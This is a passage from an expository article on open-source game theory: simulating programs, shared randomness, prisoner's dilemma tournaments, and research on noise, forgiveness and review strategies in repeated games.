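The pirates can solve this problem if their programs all receive the same random string. The programs then simulate identical histories, agree on who defected first, and hire their lawyers in the same games. For every game in which pirate 1's first defection happens on the real step, there are (1−ε)/ε games in which it happens on an earlier, simulated step. Pirate 1 gains 4 when it happens on the real step and loses at least 1 when it happens on a simulated one, so pirate 1 doesn't benefit from defecting if ε is 1/5 or less.

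Punishment can be mistaken even when the pirates agree on it, because the policy in this example is to hire a lawyer after any earlier departure from cooperation, including an accidental one. If pirate 1 slips on 1% of steps, the others jointly punish it in 3.8% of games when ε is 0.2 and in 16% when ε is 0.05.

The players could create a shared string themselves. Cooper and colleagues suggest that each player put a random seed in their program and that the programs combine all the seeds, so that no player can control the result. But everyone has to use the same string. If two players rely on different public sources, their real moves are again independent of each other's simulations.

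A player might also undermine the arrangement by using private random numbers, which no one else can reproduce. Cooper and colleagues therefore change the simulation so that it returns a special symbol instead of an action if the simulated program reads its private numbers. The other programs can then punish that program. This rule covers even a program that reads a private number and then ignores it, because no algorithm can determine, for every program, whether its action depends on the private numbers.

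Punishing any appearance of the symbol is much harsher than punishing defections. Suppose a program defects 1% of the time and uses a private number to decide when. It has to read that number in every run, so every simulation returns the symbol. If ε is 0.05, the others punish this program in 95% of games. If it took the same 1% chance from the shared string, they would punish it in 16%.

Filan objected that players would find it hard to coordinate on such a rule, since an author could reasonably think that what a program does with its own private randomness is nobody else's business. Oesterheld called this a reasonable point and said it might be worth looking for ways to make the scheme more robust. In some games private randomness does no harm, so there may be no need to punish it.

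Oesterheld argued that private randomness can be dangerous in other games. Suppose a thief picks one of 20 resources at random. The others can stop the theft only by guarding that resource, and they can guard only one. They know which one to guard if the thief's choice comes from the shared string, but if the choice is private, they guard the right one 5% of the time. In a game like this, it may be sensible to treat any private randomness as suspicious.

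Oesterheld also gave an example in which a player has a good reason for secrecy. If a program has to choose a password using the shared string, everyone else can predict it. The scheme allows this, but the programs punish anyone who uses the password to break in. Filan replied that the break-in might be part of the equilibrium the players had settled on, and Oesterheld agreed that this was possible.

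### Reading the probabilities directly

Sampling error disappears if programs disclose their probabilities. A program that can read its opponent's 95% cooperation rate doesn't have to estimate it or allow a margin for unlucky samples. In the standard game, it could punish with a probability of exactly 1.67%, the minimum that makes a 5% defection rate unprofitable.

Cooper and colleagues describe Di Giovanni and Clifton's programs as returning mixed strategies that the other programs can read. But Di Giovanni and Clifton define a program as returning an action, with a shared random signal determining which one. For each value of the signal, the agreed plan specifies one action for each player. A program runs each opponent with the signal's value from the real game and checks whether that opponent follows the plan, so a single run is enough.

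This also improves the timing of punishment. Suppose an opponent defects whenever the signal is in the lowest 5% of its range. The simulation uses the same signal value as the real game, so the opponent defects in the simulation when it also defects in the real game. With independent random numbers, 95% of the punishments of such an opponent would hit it while it was cooperating. Cooper and colleagues' shared string doesn't have this advantage, because the simulated programs receive it with some numbers missing.

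A separate shared signal makes the simulations end. It supplies one random number for each level of nesting, which all programs at that level receive. When the number is below ε, those programs cooperate or disclose their private information without waiting for further simulations, so all branches can end together. An opponent could still take its random numbers from this signal instead of from the signal that determines the actions, and its simulated and real moves would then differ.

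Di Giovanni and Clifton acknowledge that their program punishes some players who might have cooperated. Their games involve private information, such as a country's military strength, and the program can cooperate only after the others have disclosed theirs. If the number for the next level is below ε, the program cuts off any opponent that tries to run another program before disclosing. Exact copies disclose immediately in this situation, but a differently written program that first checks the others is cut off and punished. In the outermost run, this situation arises with probability ε. Deliberate deviators can also escape punishment when either of the first two levels cooperates unconditionally, which happens in 9.75% of games if ε is 0.05.

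Disclosure requires more cooperation between developers than sampling does, since a sampler only has to be able to run its opponent. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) argues that revealing source code, as Di Giovanni and Clifton's approach requires, may be impractical and lead to incompatible implementations. Di Giovanni and Clifton also warn that independently trained systems may be unable to understand each other's commitments unless their developers coordinate.

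## Tournaments: what happened when submitted programs met random opponents

Programmers have tested some of these ideas in public contests, where nobody knows in advance which opponents a program will meet. Alex Mennen ran the best-known one on LessWrong in 2013. The 21 entries were functions written in Scheme, a dialect of the programming language Lisp. Each entry played every other entry once, with ten seconds to read or run the opponent's code and choose a move.

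Two cooperators got 2 points each, and two defectors got 1 each. If only one player defected, it got 3 and the other got 0. Cooperation was therefore worth 2 points to the other player, compared with 3 in the standard game, so deterring deliberate defection required a punishment share of 1/2 instead of 1/3. If a program crashed or ran out of time, it received the payoff it would have received for cooperating, and its opponent received the payoff for playing against a defector.

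The top three scores were 39, 38 and 36. According to *Prisoner's dilemma tournament results*, all three programs ignored the opponent's code and acted at random. Margaret Sy's winning program defected 80% of the time, and the other two defected half the time.

### How the simulating programs treated the random ones

Many of the simulating programs ran their opponents very few times. The contest rules included a sample program that ran its opponent once against an unconditional cooperator and cooperated only if the opponent did. If the opponent cooperates at random half the time, this program defects in half of its matches, and in half of those the opponent cooperates in the match itself.

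Before the deadline, an entrant encouraged others to submit mimics that simulate each other down to a chosen depth and then cooperate. The depth makes no difference against a random program, because the random program never runs the mimic's code and the chain stops after one simulation.

One entrant, HonoreDB, did repeat a test. It ran its opponent twice against a disguised constant defector and defected if the opponent cooperated both times. Otherwise it acted as a mimic. The test was meant to catch programs that cooperate with anyone. With ε = 0.05, a single run would wrongly classify a grounded mirror as such a program in 5% of matches, and two runs reduce this to 0.25%. But a program that cooperates at random 95% of the time fails the test in 90% of matches, even though it is far more cooperative than most entrants.

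Another entrant, selbram, explained in the comments that a random program can by chance produce whatever sequence of moves a simulator checks for. According to selbram, a few entries got around this but still did no better than the random programs.

Programs would have gained little by identifying the random opponents. An opponent that ignores code can't retaliate, so defecting against it always earns 1 point more than cooperating. But a program using the copy rule already defects in half of its matches against each of the two 50% programs and in 80% of those against Sy's. Always defecting against all three would have gained it an average of only 1.2 points in total.

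A commenter suggested running the opponent ten times, following the majority, and treating a close split as a sign of randomness. A program that defects whenever it sees six or fewer cooperations would defect against a 50% cooperator in 83% of matches, against Sy's program in 99.9%, and against a 95% cooperator in 0.1%. This is a threshold rule with a wide tolerance margin, and nobody in the discussion reported entering one.

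The random programs at the top of the table cooperated half the time or less, so they would fail an 85% standard. Samplers that punished them were often wrong about the move they would make, but not about their low rate of cooperation. The tournament therefore provides little evidence about how samplers treat a program that mostly cooperates and occasionally defects.

### Defections with other causes

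Some mutual defections had little to do with how the opponent behaved in simulation. BloodyShrimp, who tied for fourth place, wrote that most of the non-random mutual defections involving their program came from opponents with unusual triggers based on the source text. Others came from the program's own test, which checked whether the opponent's code changed size between simulations.

The last-place entry searched its opponent's code for keywords. It cooperated with selbram's program because the code contained "quine", a term for a program that reproduces its own source. It would also have cooperated with a simple program that always defects, because that program's code contained none of the words "quine", "eval" or "thread".

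Another commenter had planned to treat certain uses of the random-number function as defection, but BloodyShrimp warned that punishing unfamiliar language features would lead to too much mutual defection. The first commenter's main idea, which was more promising, was to estimate how much a program's own choice affects its opponent's and cooperate if the effect is large enough. Unlike counting defections alone, this would distinguish a mirror with a little built-in randomness from a program that ignores its opponent.

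Time limits caused other defections. Several simulators started a timer and defected if the opponent took too long. Quinn's entry exploited the ten-second limit by waiting nine seconds and then defecting, unless it was playing an unconditional cooperator. Any program that sampled it twice in a row would run out of time and get 0 points instead of the 1 point for mutual defection. Defecting after a timeout was the right response to this opponent.

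### Did the best programs win?

Commenters argued that one match per pair was far too few to rank the programs. The three unconditional cooperators were identical but scored 24, 26 and 28. The two 50% programs also used the same strategy but finished 2 points apart. Over 20 matches, a 50% program's own random choices give its score a standard deviation of 2.2 points, not counting randomness in its opponents' moves.

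Sy's program was lucky to defect in 19 of its 20 matches. On average it would defect in 16, and it would defect in as many as 19 only about 7% of the time. Each defection adds a point, so the three extra defections account for 3 of its 39 points.

One commenter ran the whole tournament another 100 times:

| Program | Original score | Average of 100 reruns | Rank in reruns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinn: usually waits, then defects | 33 | 37.1 | 1 |
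| selbram: mimic with an extra check | 34 | 36.2 | 2 |
| Margaret Sy: defects 80% of the time | 39 | 35.0 | 3 |
| THE BLACK KNIGHT: defects 50% of the time | 36 | 32.5 | 6 |
| rpglover64: defects 50% of the time | 38 | 32.0 | 7 |
| Three unconditional cooperators | 24, 26, 28 | 26.1 each | 16–18 |

The random programs still did fairly well, but they no longer took the top places. Selbram's program was designed to cooperate with proper mimics, but it defected in every match of the original tournament.

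The reruns also give a rough estimate of how strongly the field punished random defection. Sy's program defected 30 percentage points more often than the 50% programs. Judging by the average scores, the 18 opponents they had in common defected about 11 percentage points more often against Sy's program than against the 50% programs. That is a punishment share of about 0.36, well below the 0.5 needed for deterrence, so defecting more often raised a program's score.

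Rerunning the tournament can't correct for an unusual set of entries. If three grounded mirrors had replaced the three unconditional cooperators, a constant defector would have lost almost 6 points. A contest this small can reveal bugs and loopholes that theory leaves out, but its ranking may not hold for a different set of entries.

If only the ranking counts, a program benefits when its rivals lose points, which was the purpose of Quinn's nine-second wait. Punishing a cooperative opponent by mistake therefore hurts a program's result less than it would in the underlying game. Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Competitions Without Spiteful Incentives* discusses how to reward entrants in such tournaments.

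### Later contests

In 2014, LessWrong users held a tournament in which programs could simulate their opponents and each match lasted 100 rounds. Many entrants used simulation to check whether defecting near the end would be punished. One program, AnderBot, sometimes defected at random. When the organizer ran it against a copy of itself, the two cooperated until one defected by chance, and then both defected for the rest of the match.

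Players in *The Darwin Game* (2020) chose a number from 0 to 5 each turn and scored that number if the two choices added up to 5 or less. One entrant, Multicore, wrote a program that simulated several turns ahead to find the highest-scoring sequence of moves. Random behavior would make these predictions useless, so the program simulated only opponents whose code contained at most two opening parentheses. Defining the two required functions used both, leaving none to call a random-number generator. Against everyone else, the program used a simpler strategy based on past moves. This screen also rejected many predictable programs, but the program did not treat failing it as a defection.

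An entrant of the same name won Manifold's *Which <=240 character program wins the iterated prisoner's dilemma?*, a contest on a prediction-market site. Matches lasted between 1 and 100 games and used the same payoffs as in 2013. Of 62 submissions, 42 remained after disqualifications. The winning program simulated its opponent's next move and the opponent's responses to two defections in a row. If the results were cooperate, defect, defect, it played tit for tat, and otherwise it defected. To avoid an endless chain of simulations, it ran the opponent against tit for tat instead of against itself.

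The test takes three simulations, each with a different history, so the program has only one sample of each response. An opponent that cooperates at random half the time passes in an eighth of games. The winner therefore defects against it about 94% of the time, which is close to the best response.

The same rule would do badly against a tit-for-tat program that slips. Suppose the opponent defects by mistake 5% of the time when it would have cooperated. A slip in the simulation makes the winner defect, and the opponent retaliates in the next game. The winner correctly predicts that retaliation and defects again, so cooperation never resumes. A slip in the real game has the same result. Cooperation survives each game with probability 0.95², or about 90%, so it ends within ten games 64% of the time.

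The contest included two versions of a strategy that repeats its last move if the opponent cooperated and switches if the opponent defected. The version without noise scored 57.2, and the version that reversed its choice 5% of the time scored 52.8. The noise may explain part of this gap, but two programs that always defected also scored differently in the same tournament, at 57.0 and 61.1. Programs that behaved identically could get different scores because some entries based their moves on the opponent's identification number.

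A 50% random program finished third from last when Multicore averaged 100 runs of the tournament, ahead of only the two unconditional cooperators. Many of the other entries were versions of tit for tat or stopped cooperating permanently after a defection. Matches usually lasted many games, so these programs could punish the random program's actual moves without having to rely on simulation.

The rules for a planned sequel on Manifold let authors set a time limit for each simulation. If the simulation didn't finish, the program received an empty result instead of a move. Multicore reported that even simple opponents regularly timed out at 200 milliseconds, though this probably depended on the computer. With one second per game, a program could make at most five 200-millisecond runs one after another. If an opponent cooperates with 95% probability, five runs contain at least one defection 23%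 of the time, even if none of them times out.

### When running out of time counts as defection

A program that defects after a timeout treats missing information as evidence of bad intent. The program with a one-second limit in *A failed solution to open-source game theory* is called BudgetBot.

The post pairs BudgetBot with an inspector, a program designed to avoid simulation. The inspector replaces every call for the opponent's move in BudgetBot's code with "cooperate", then checks whether the edited code can still defect. It can't, because nothing slow remains to trigger the timer, so the inspector cooperates. But in the real game, BudgetBot has to run the inspector, and it defects if this takes more than a second. With the standard payoffs, BudgetBot then gets 4 and the inspector gets 0, although BudgetBot was meant to reciprocate.

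Two BudgetBots always defect against each other, because they keep simulating each other until the outermost timer runs out. Both are meant to copy cooperation, but they score 1 each instead of 3.

With ε = 0.05, doubling the limit from 50 nested simulations to 100 reduces timeouts against a grounded mirror from the 7.3% of games calculated earlier to 0.6%. Restarting after the first timeout works about equally well, because each further step has the same 5% chance of ending the chain however long it has already run.

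Cooperating after a timeout would prevent these mistakes but would reward opponents that stall on purpose, as Quinn's program did. A commenter on the post suggested limiting computation steps instead of time, with each program passing part of its allowance to the simulations it starts. A busy computer could then no longer cause a timeout, but a program could still run out of steps before reaching an answer.

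### Programs written by language models

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner tested how well language models predict strategies, and also had a model write programs to play against each other. In each of ten independent runs, two agents based on the model Kimi K2 submitted programs for ten matches of ten rounds. Before writing a new program, each agent could read its opponent's program from the previous match. Some agents were told only to maximize their payoff, some were also told not to deceive or exploit, and others were told to deceive where useful.

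Of the programs that agents wrote after the first match, 90.1% showed some reaction to the opponent's previous program. But the programs themselves analyzed their opponent's code most in the first match and much less afterward. In the prisoner's dilemma, the agents mostly settled on simple variants of tit for tat, which respond to moves instead of code. One program for a different game simulated its opponent's reply, but it assumed a greedy opponent instead of running the opponent's code.

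The prediction test suggests that language models are less easily misled by wording than the 2013 keyword checks were. When the researchers replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string, the best model's accuracy fell only from 87.6% to 84.2%.

Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, use a language model to rewrite a program as the best response to an opponent's code. Their system plays the game with each version and reports the payoffs and any coding errors to the model. The method solved several coordination games and a task in which agents gather food together. Repeated play could reveal a random opponent's average behavior, but this play happens during development, and the finished program doesn't have to sample anything.

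*RevengeBench* (2026) has a coding agent repeatedly revise a program to beat a fixed opponent. The agent receives the opponent's actual source code, a reconstruction of it from an earlier stage of the experiment, or no opponent code. The instructions discourage exploits that would fail if the opponent's code changed slightly. Here too, the agent learns from results between rounds.

None of these three designs tests whether a program should run a randomizing opponent several times before choosing its move. A direct test could enter a program that cooperates 95% of the time and compare the copy rule, which punishes it in 5% of games, with the graduated 20-run rule from the section on deterrence, which punishes it in 1.9%. Detecting that difference with 80% probability at the 5% significance level would take about 540 games per rule, but each program in the 2013 tournament played any given opponent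 only once.

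## Repeated games with noise: evidence on retaliation spirals and forgiveness

Researchers have studied accidental defection in repeated games for decades. Some of their findings also apply to programs that run their opponent once, since Oesterheld proved that these programs inherit properties of repeated-game strategies that react to the last move. For example, two grounded mirrors with ε = 0.05 in effect play tit for tat for an average of 20 rounds, including the real one.

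A chain of simulations is only partly comparable to a repeated game, because all its rounds before the last are imaginary and nobody earns anything in them. The chain also always starts from cooperation. Its noise has to come from the programs' random numbers or from faults in running them, whereas noise in a repeated game comes from outside, as when a hand slips or a message gets lost.

### One error between two tit-for-tat players

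Suppose two tit-for-tat players are cooperating when player 1 defects by accident. Player 2 copies the defection in the next round, while player 1 copies player 2's earlier cooperation. From then on they take turns defecting. In the standard game, each player alternates between getting 4 and 0, an average of 2 per round instead of the 3 they would get by cooperating. The alternation continues until another error either restores cooperation or makes both defect at once.

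Let η be the probability that an intended move flips to the opposite one, and r the probability that a player cooperates in a given round. The other player copies that move in the next round and cooperates with probability

(1−η)r + η(1−r).

The cooperation rate r stays constant only at 1/2, however small the error rate η is. A lower error rate only slows the decline. Starting from cooperation, the cooperation rate in round t is 1/2 + (1−2η)ᵗ/2. It falls to 75% by about round 34 if 1% of moves flip, and by about round 346 if 0.1% do. *Automata representation of successful strategies for social dilemmas* points out that two such players eventually earn no more than two players who choose at random.

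If errors only turn cooperation into defection, the long-run cooperation rate is zero instead of one half, just as it is zero for very long chains of mirrors.

### Forgiving at random

Generous tit for tat always cooperates after cooperation, and cooperates with probability g after a defection. The right value of g depends on the payoffs. Let T be the payoff for defecting against a cooperator, R for mutual cooperation, P for mutual defection and S for cooperating with a defector. The most forgiveness that still deters defection is the smaller of

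1 − (T−R)/(R−S) and (R−P)/(T−P).

The first limit applies to an opponent that defects once. It gains T−R immediately and loses R−S in the next round with probability 1−g. The second applies to a constant defector, which averages gT + (1−g)P and should get no more than R. In the standard game, both limits are 2/3, consistent with the minimum punishment share of 1/3. Axelrod's tournaments used payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, which make defection more tempting and lower the first limit to 1/3.

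Two players who use this strategy defect at a long-run rate of

η / [1 − (1−2η)(1−g)].

If noise flips 1% of moves, two tit-for-tat players defect 50% of the time in the long run. If both forgive one defection in ten, the rate falls to 8.5%, and if they forgive two in three, it falls to 1.5%.

Errors also slightly reduce how much forgiveness is safe, since some intended punishments turn into cooperation by accident. *Cooperation in alternating interactions with memory constraints* gives the limit for games in which players take turns, much as copies do in a chain of simulations. If cooperating costs c and gives the other player b, g can be at most

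1 − c/[(1−2η)b].

For b/c = 3, as in the standard game, the highest safe value of g is 0.66 when 1% of moves flip, 0.63 when 5% do, and zero when a third do. Setting g at exactly 2/3 therefore leaves no margin for flipped moves, and a value near 0.6 would be safer.

### Contrition needs a record

Contrite tit for tat avoids the feud by having a player who defected by accident accept the other's retaliation and keep cooperating. Win-stay, lose-shift, or Pavlov, cooperates if both players made the same move in the last round and defects otherwise. The table shows what happens after player 1 defects by accident and there are no further errors, with player 1's move listed first.

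| Both players use | Error | Next round | Round after | Then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit for tat | D, C | C, D | D, C | C, D |
| Contrite tit for tat | D, C | C, D | C, C | C, C |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | D, C | D, D | C, C | C, C |

With contrition, an accident lowers each player's total payoff by 2, and a deliberate defector still faces retaliation every time. But contrition ends the alternating defections only if the player who made the mistake is contrite. If player 1 makes the mistake and uses plain tit for tat, the defections continue even if player 2 is contrite, because player 2 has nothing to atone for.

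A program that runs its opponent once can't do this. Suppose a copy deep in the chain defects by mistake and the copy above it retaliates. The next copy up belongs to the program that made the mistake, so it should accept the punishment. But it receives only a single defection and can't determine from that whether its own program provoked it. It would need a history of what both programs did one step earlier. The time-step programs of Cooper and colleagues have such a history, and their check for justified punishment serves a similar purpose.

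Win-stay, lose-shift also needs the player's own last move, and it is easy to exploit. Against a constant defector it cooperates every other round, so in the standard game the defector averages 2.5 and the player averages 0.5.

### Computer tournaments with noise

Wu and Axelrod (1995), in *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, used tournaments, simulated evolution and theory to compare generous tit for tat, contrite tit for tat and Pavlov. Generous tit for tat did very well among strategies that had not adapted to noise. Contrite tit for tat did even better among strategies that had adapted, because it restored cooperation quickly without inviting exploitation. Pavlov did not do consistently well.

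*Is it Accidental or Intentional?* (Au and Nau, 2006) describes a later program, DBS, that tries to work out which defections are accidents. DBS competed in a noisy tournament of 165 programs in 2005. It learns regularities in the opponent's behavior, such as "cooperates after mutual cooperation". When a move breaks a well-established rule, DBS initially treats it as noise and changes its model only if the new behavior persists. It then searches ahead for its own best move. This method works best if the opponent's strategy is mostly deterministic, since deliberate random defections look like accidents.

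Harper, Knight and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning Produces Dominant Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, ran a tournament of 176 strategies 50,000 times with 5% of moves flipped. DBS won at least three quarters of the runs, with an average score of 2.57 per round. Two strategies that the researchers had trained in noisy games came next, with 2.53 and 2.52. Without noise, DBS came twelfth, and it did not win at 1% noise either, at least with its default settings. Its advantage therefore seems to depend on how well its assumptions match the actual error rate.

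A strategy could do well without being forgiving. Spiteful tit for tat, which defects forever once the opponent has defected twice in a row, came ninth at 5% noise, while plain tit for tat did not make the top 15. Spiteful tit for tat scored 2.383, almost the same as OmegaTFT, which was designed to recover from noise and scored 2.387. With so many different opponents, a strategy can make up for lost cooperation by giving up quickly on players that would have exploited it.

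Axelrod's second tournament, held around 1980, had no noise, and tit for tat won. Knight, Campbell and colleagues got the original Fortran programs running again and replayed the tournament 25,000 times (*Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, 2025). Tit for tat won 63% of the replays. Otto Borufsen's entry, which plays much like tit for tat but can break out of alternating defections and mutual defection, won 31%.

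The researchers then flipped 1% of moves. The average cooperation rate among the 63 programs fell from 75% to 65%, and the ranking changed a lot. Borufsen's program came tenth, ahead of tit for tat. The winner cooperated 61% of the time, below both the average and tit for tat's 70%. Knight and colleagues note that the test is somewhat unfair, since many of the programmers would have added error correction had they known about the noise.

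The researchers combined the old entries with a modern library, making 272 strategies in total. The best old entry came fifth at 1% noise and third at 5%. Mechanisms that had helped little in the original tournament became valuable once moves could go wrong.

Plain tit for tat does badly under noise in all of these tournaments, but the best amount of forgiveness varies with the opponents. Programs written for a noiseless game punish accidents harshly, and a large library of strategies contains many opponents worth exploiting.

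### How people respond to accidental defections

Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber, in *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, had 384 people play repeated prisoner's dilemmas at a Harvard laboratory. After each round, the game continued with probability 7/8, so games lasted about eight rounds on average. Two mirrors with ε = 1/8 would act out games of the same average length. The computer flipped each chosen move with probability 0, 1/16 or 1/8, depending on the session. Players knew the error rate and learned when their own move had been flipped, but they saw only their partner's final move, not whether it had been flipped.

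The researchers varied the benefit-to-cost ratio b/c between 1.5 and 4 at the highest error rate, and used all three error rates at b/c = 4. They measured how often a player kept cooperating after the partner's first defection, which they call leniency, and how often a player who had started punishing went back to cooperation, which they call forgiveness. These are the results for b/c = 4, from the last four games of each session:

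| Error rate | Overall cooperation | Leniency | Forgiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78% | 42% | 19% |
| 1/16 | 82% | 77% | 47% |
| 1/8 | 59% | 66% | 32% |

Many players wrote afterward that they had not retaliated against a first defection because they assumed it was an error. Leniency fell from the middle error rate to the highest, which surprised the researchers, but the drop was only marginally significant.

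A first defection may be more likely to be deliberate than accidental. At the highest error rate, the researchers estimated that 23% of players always tried to defect. If everyone else tries to cooperate at first, only 32% of first-round defections are accidents, and the constant defectors produce the rest. If a partner cooperates in the first round and defects in the second, the chance that the defection is an accident is 77%. Anyone choosing a sampler's threshold faces the same problem, because what a given number of defections implies depends on which programs are common.

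At an error rate of 1/8, leniency was 63% to 67% when b/c was 2 or more. It was much lower when b/c was 1.5, where constant defection is the only equilibrium, although the paper gives the figure as 17% in one place and 29% in another. The standard game's b/c of 3 lies between the two highest ratios in the experiment, 2.5 and 4.

The researchers also estimated that, at b/c = 4 and an error rate of 1/16, about 24% of people retaliated only after two defections in a row, 42% only after three, and just 4% used plain tit for tat. Most of this leniency apparently came from remembering several rounds, rather than from forgiving at random as generous tit for tat does.

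At b/c = 4 and an error rate of 1/8, retaliating only after two defections would have earned 29.7 points per game against the strategies people used, slightly more than the 29.0 for plain tit for tat. Constant defection would have earned 21.0. Longer games would leave more time for retaliation spirals to lower tit for tat's score.

The lenient strategy can also be exploited. An opponent can defect every second round without triggering retaliation, which would earn it 3.5 per round in the standard game without errors. Fudenberg and colleagues calculated that defecting in the first round and then waiting for two defections before retaliating would have earned slightly more than any strategy people used, but they found no one using it. Programmers who can read their opponent's code would be more likely to notice such an opportunity.

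FORRT's replication atlas entry *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive* lists one attempt to repeat the study, a successful one in 2016. In a follow-up experiment, Rand and Fudenberg let players see what their partner had intended. Cooperation rose to about the level of games without noise, and most players responded only to intentions. This suggests that much of the damage from noise comes from not knowing whether the other player meant to defect.

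### Review strategies

The closest counterpart to a threshold sampler is the review strategy, which the economist Roy Radner studied in the 1980s in his work on long-term relationships between an employer and a worker. The employer sees only results, which depend partly on luck, and adds them up over a long review phase instead of reacting to each bad one. If the total falls more than a set margin below what an honest worker would produce, a penalty phase follows. Then a new review starts from zero.

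In the standard game, two players could cooperate for 100 rounds while counting each other's defections, then penalize anyone who exceeded a limit. Suppose each player defects by mistake in 5% of rounds. If the limit is 11 defections, an honest player is wrongly penalized 0.4% of the time. The next table gives the lowest limit that keeps this rate within 1% when the count covers more rounds. The last column shows roughly how much a player could gain by adding deliberate defections until they reach the limit.

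| Rounds in review | Defections tolerated | Wrongful penalties | Possible gain per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 11 | 0.4% | 0.06 |
| 1,000 | 67 | 0.7% | 0.017 |
| 10,000 | 551 | 1.0% | 0.005 |

The allowance for bad luck grows only with the square root of the number of rounds, so a long review can be both lenient and hard to exploit. A player who defects throughout a 100-round review gains about 95, and each round of mutual defection lowers the player's payoff by about 1.9, so the penalty phase must also be long, at least 51 rounds.

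With these numbers, two honest players average about 2.89 per round, compared with 2.90 if they never punished. Two tit-for-tat players with the same one-way slips would eventually defect permanently and get 1 each per round.

A sampler's n runs correspond to the review, and its real move corresponds to the penalty. Defections in the simulations don't lower the sampler's payoff, whereas Radner's employer suffers every bad result during the review. A player under review can also keep count of its own defections, which an opponent in independent simulated runs can't do. The player can therefore save its deliberate defections for the end, and once it has exceeded the allowance, it has no reason to cooperate until the next review.

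Some entries in Axelrod's tournament used similar rules. Borufsen's program checked the opponent's cooperation rate every 25 rounds and switched to defection if the opponent seemed random or very uncooperative. In later rounds, Danny Champion's program punished a defection only if the opponent's overall cooperation rate was below 60%, and even then not always. This rule was so lenient that, with Axelrod's payoffs, an opponent could cooperate in just 60% of the later rounds and average 3.8 points per round instead of the 3 from mutual cooperation. Champion's program came second in the original tournament and twelfth in the replays.

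People don't seem to use strategies that cooperate until the partner's share of defections passes a threshold, at least in short games. Fudenberg and colleagues tested for these strategies and found no significant use of them. Eight rounds may be too few for a count of defections to be informative.

Radner's players avoid feuds partly because defections during a penalty phase don't count toward the next review. The nested samplers that collapsed under a strict threshold had no such rule.
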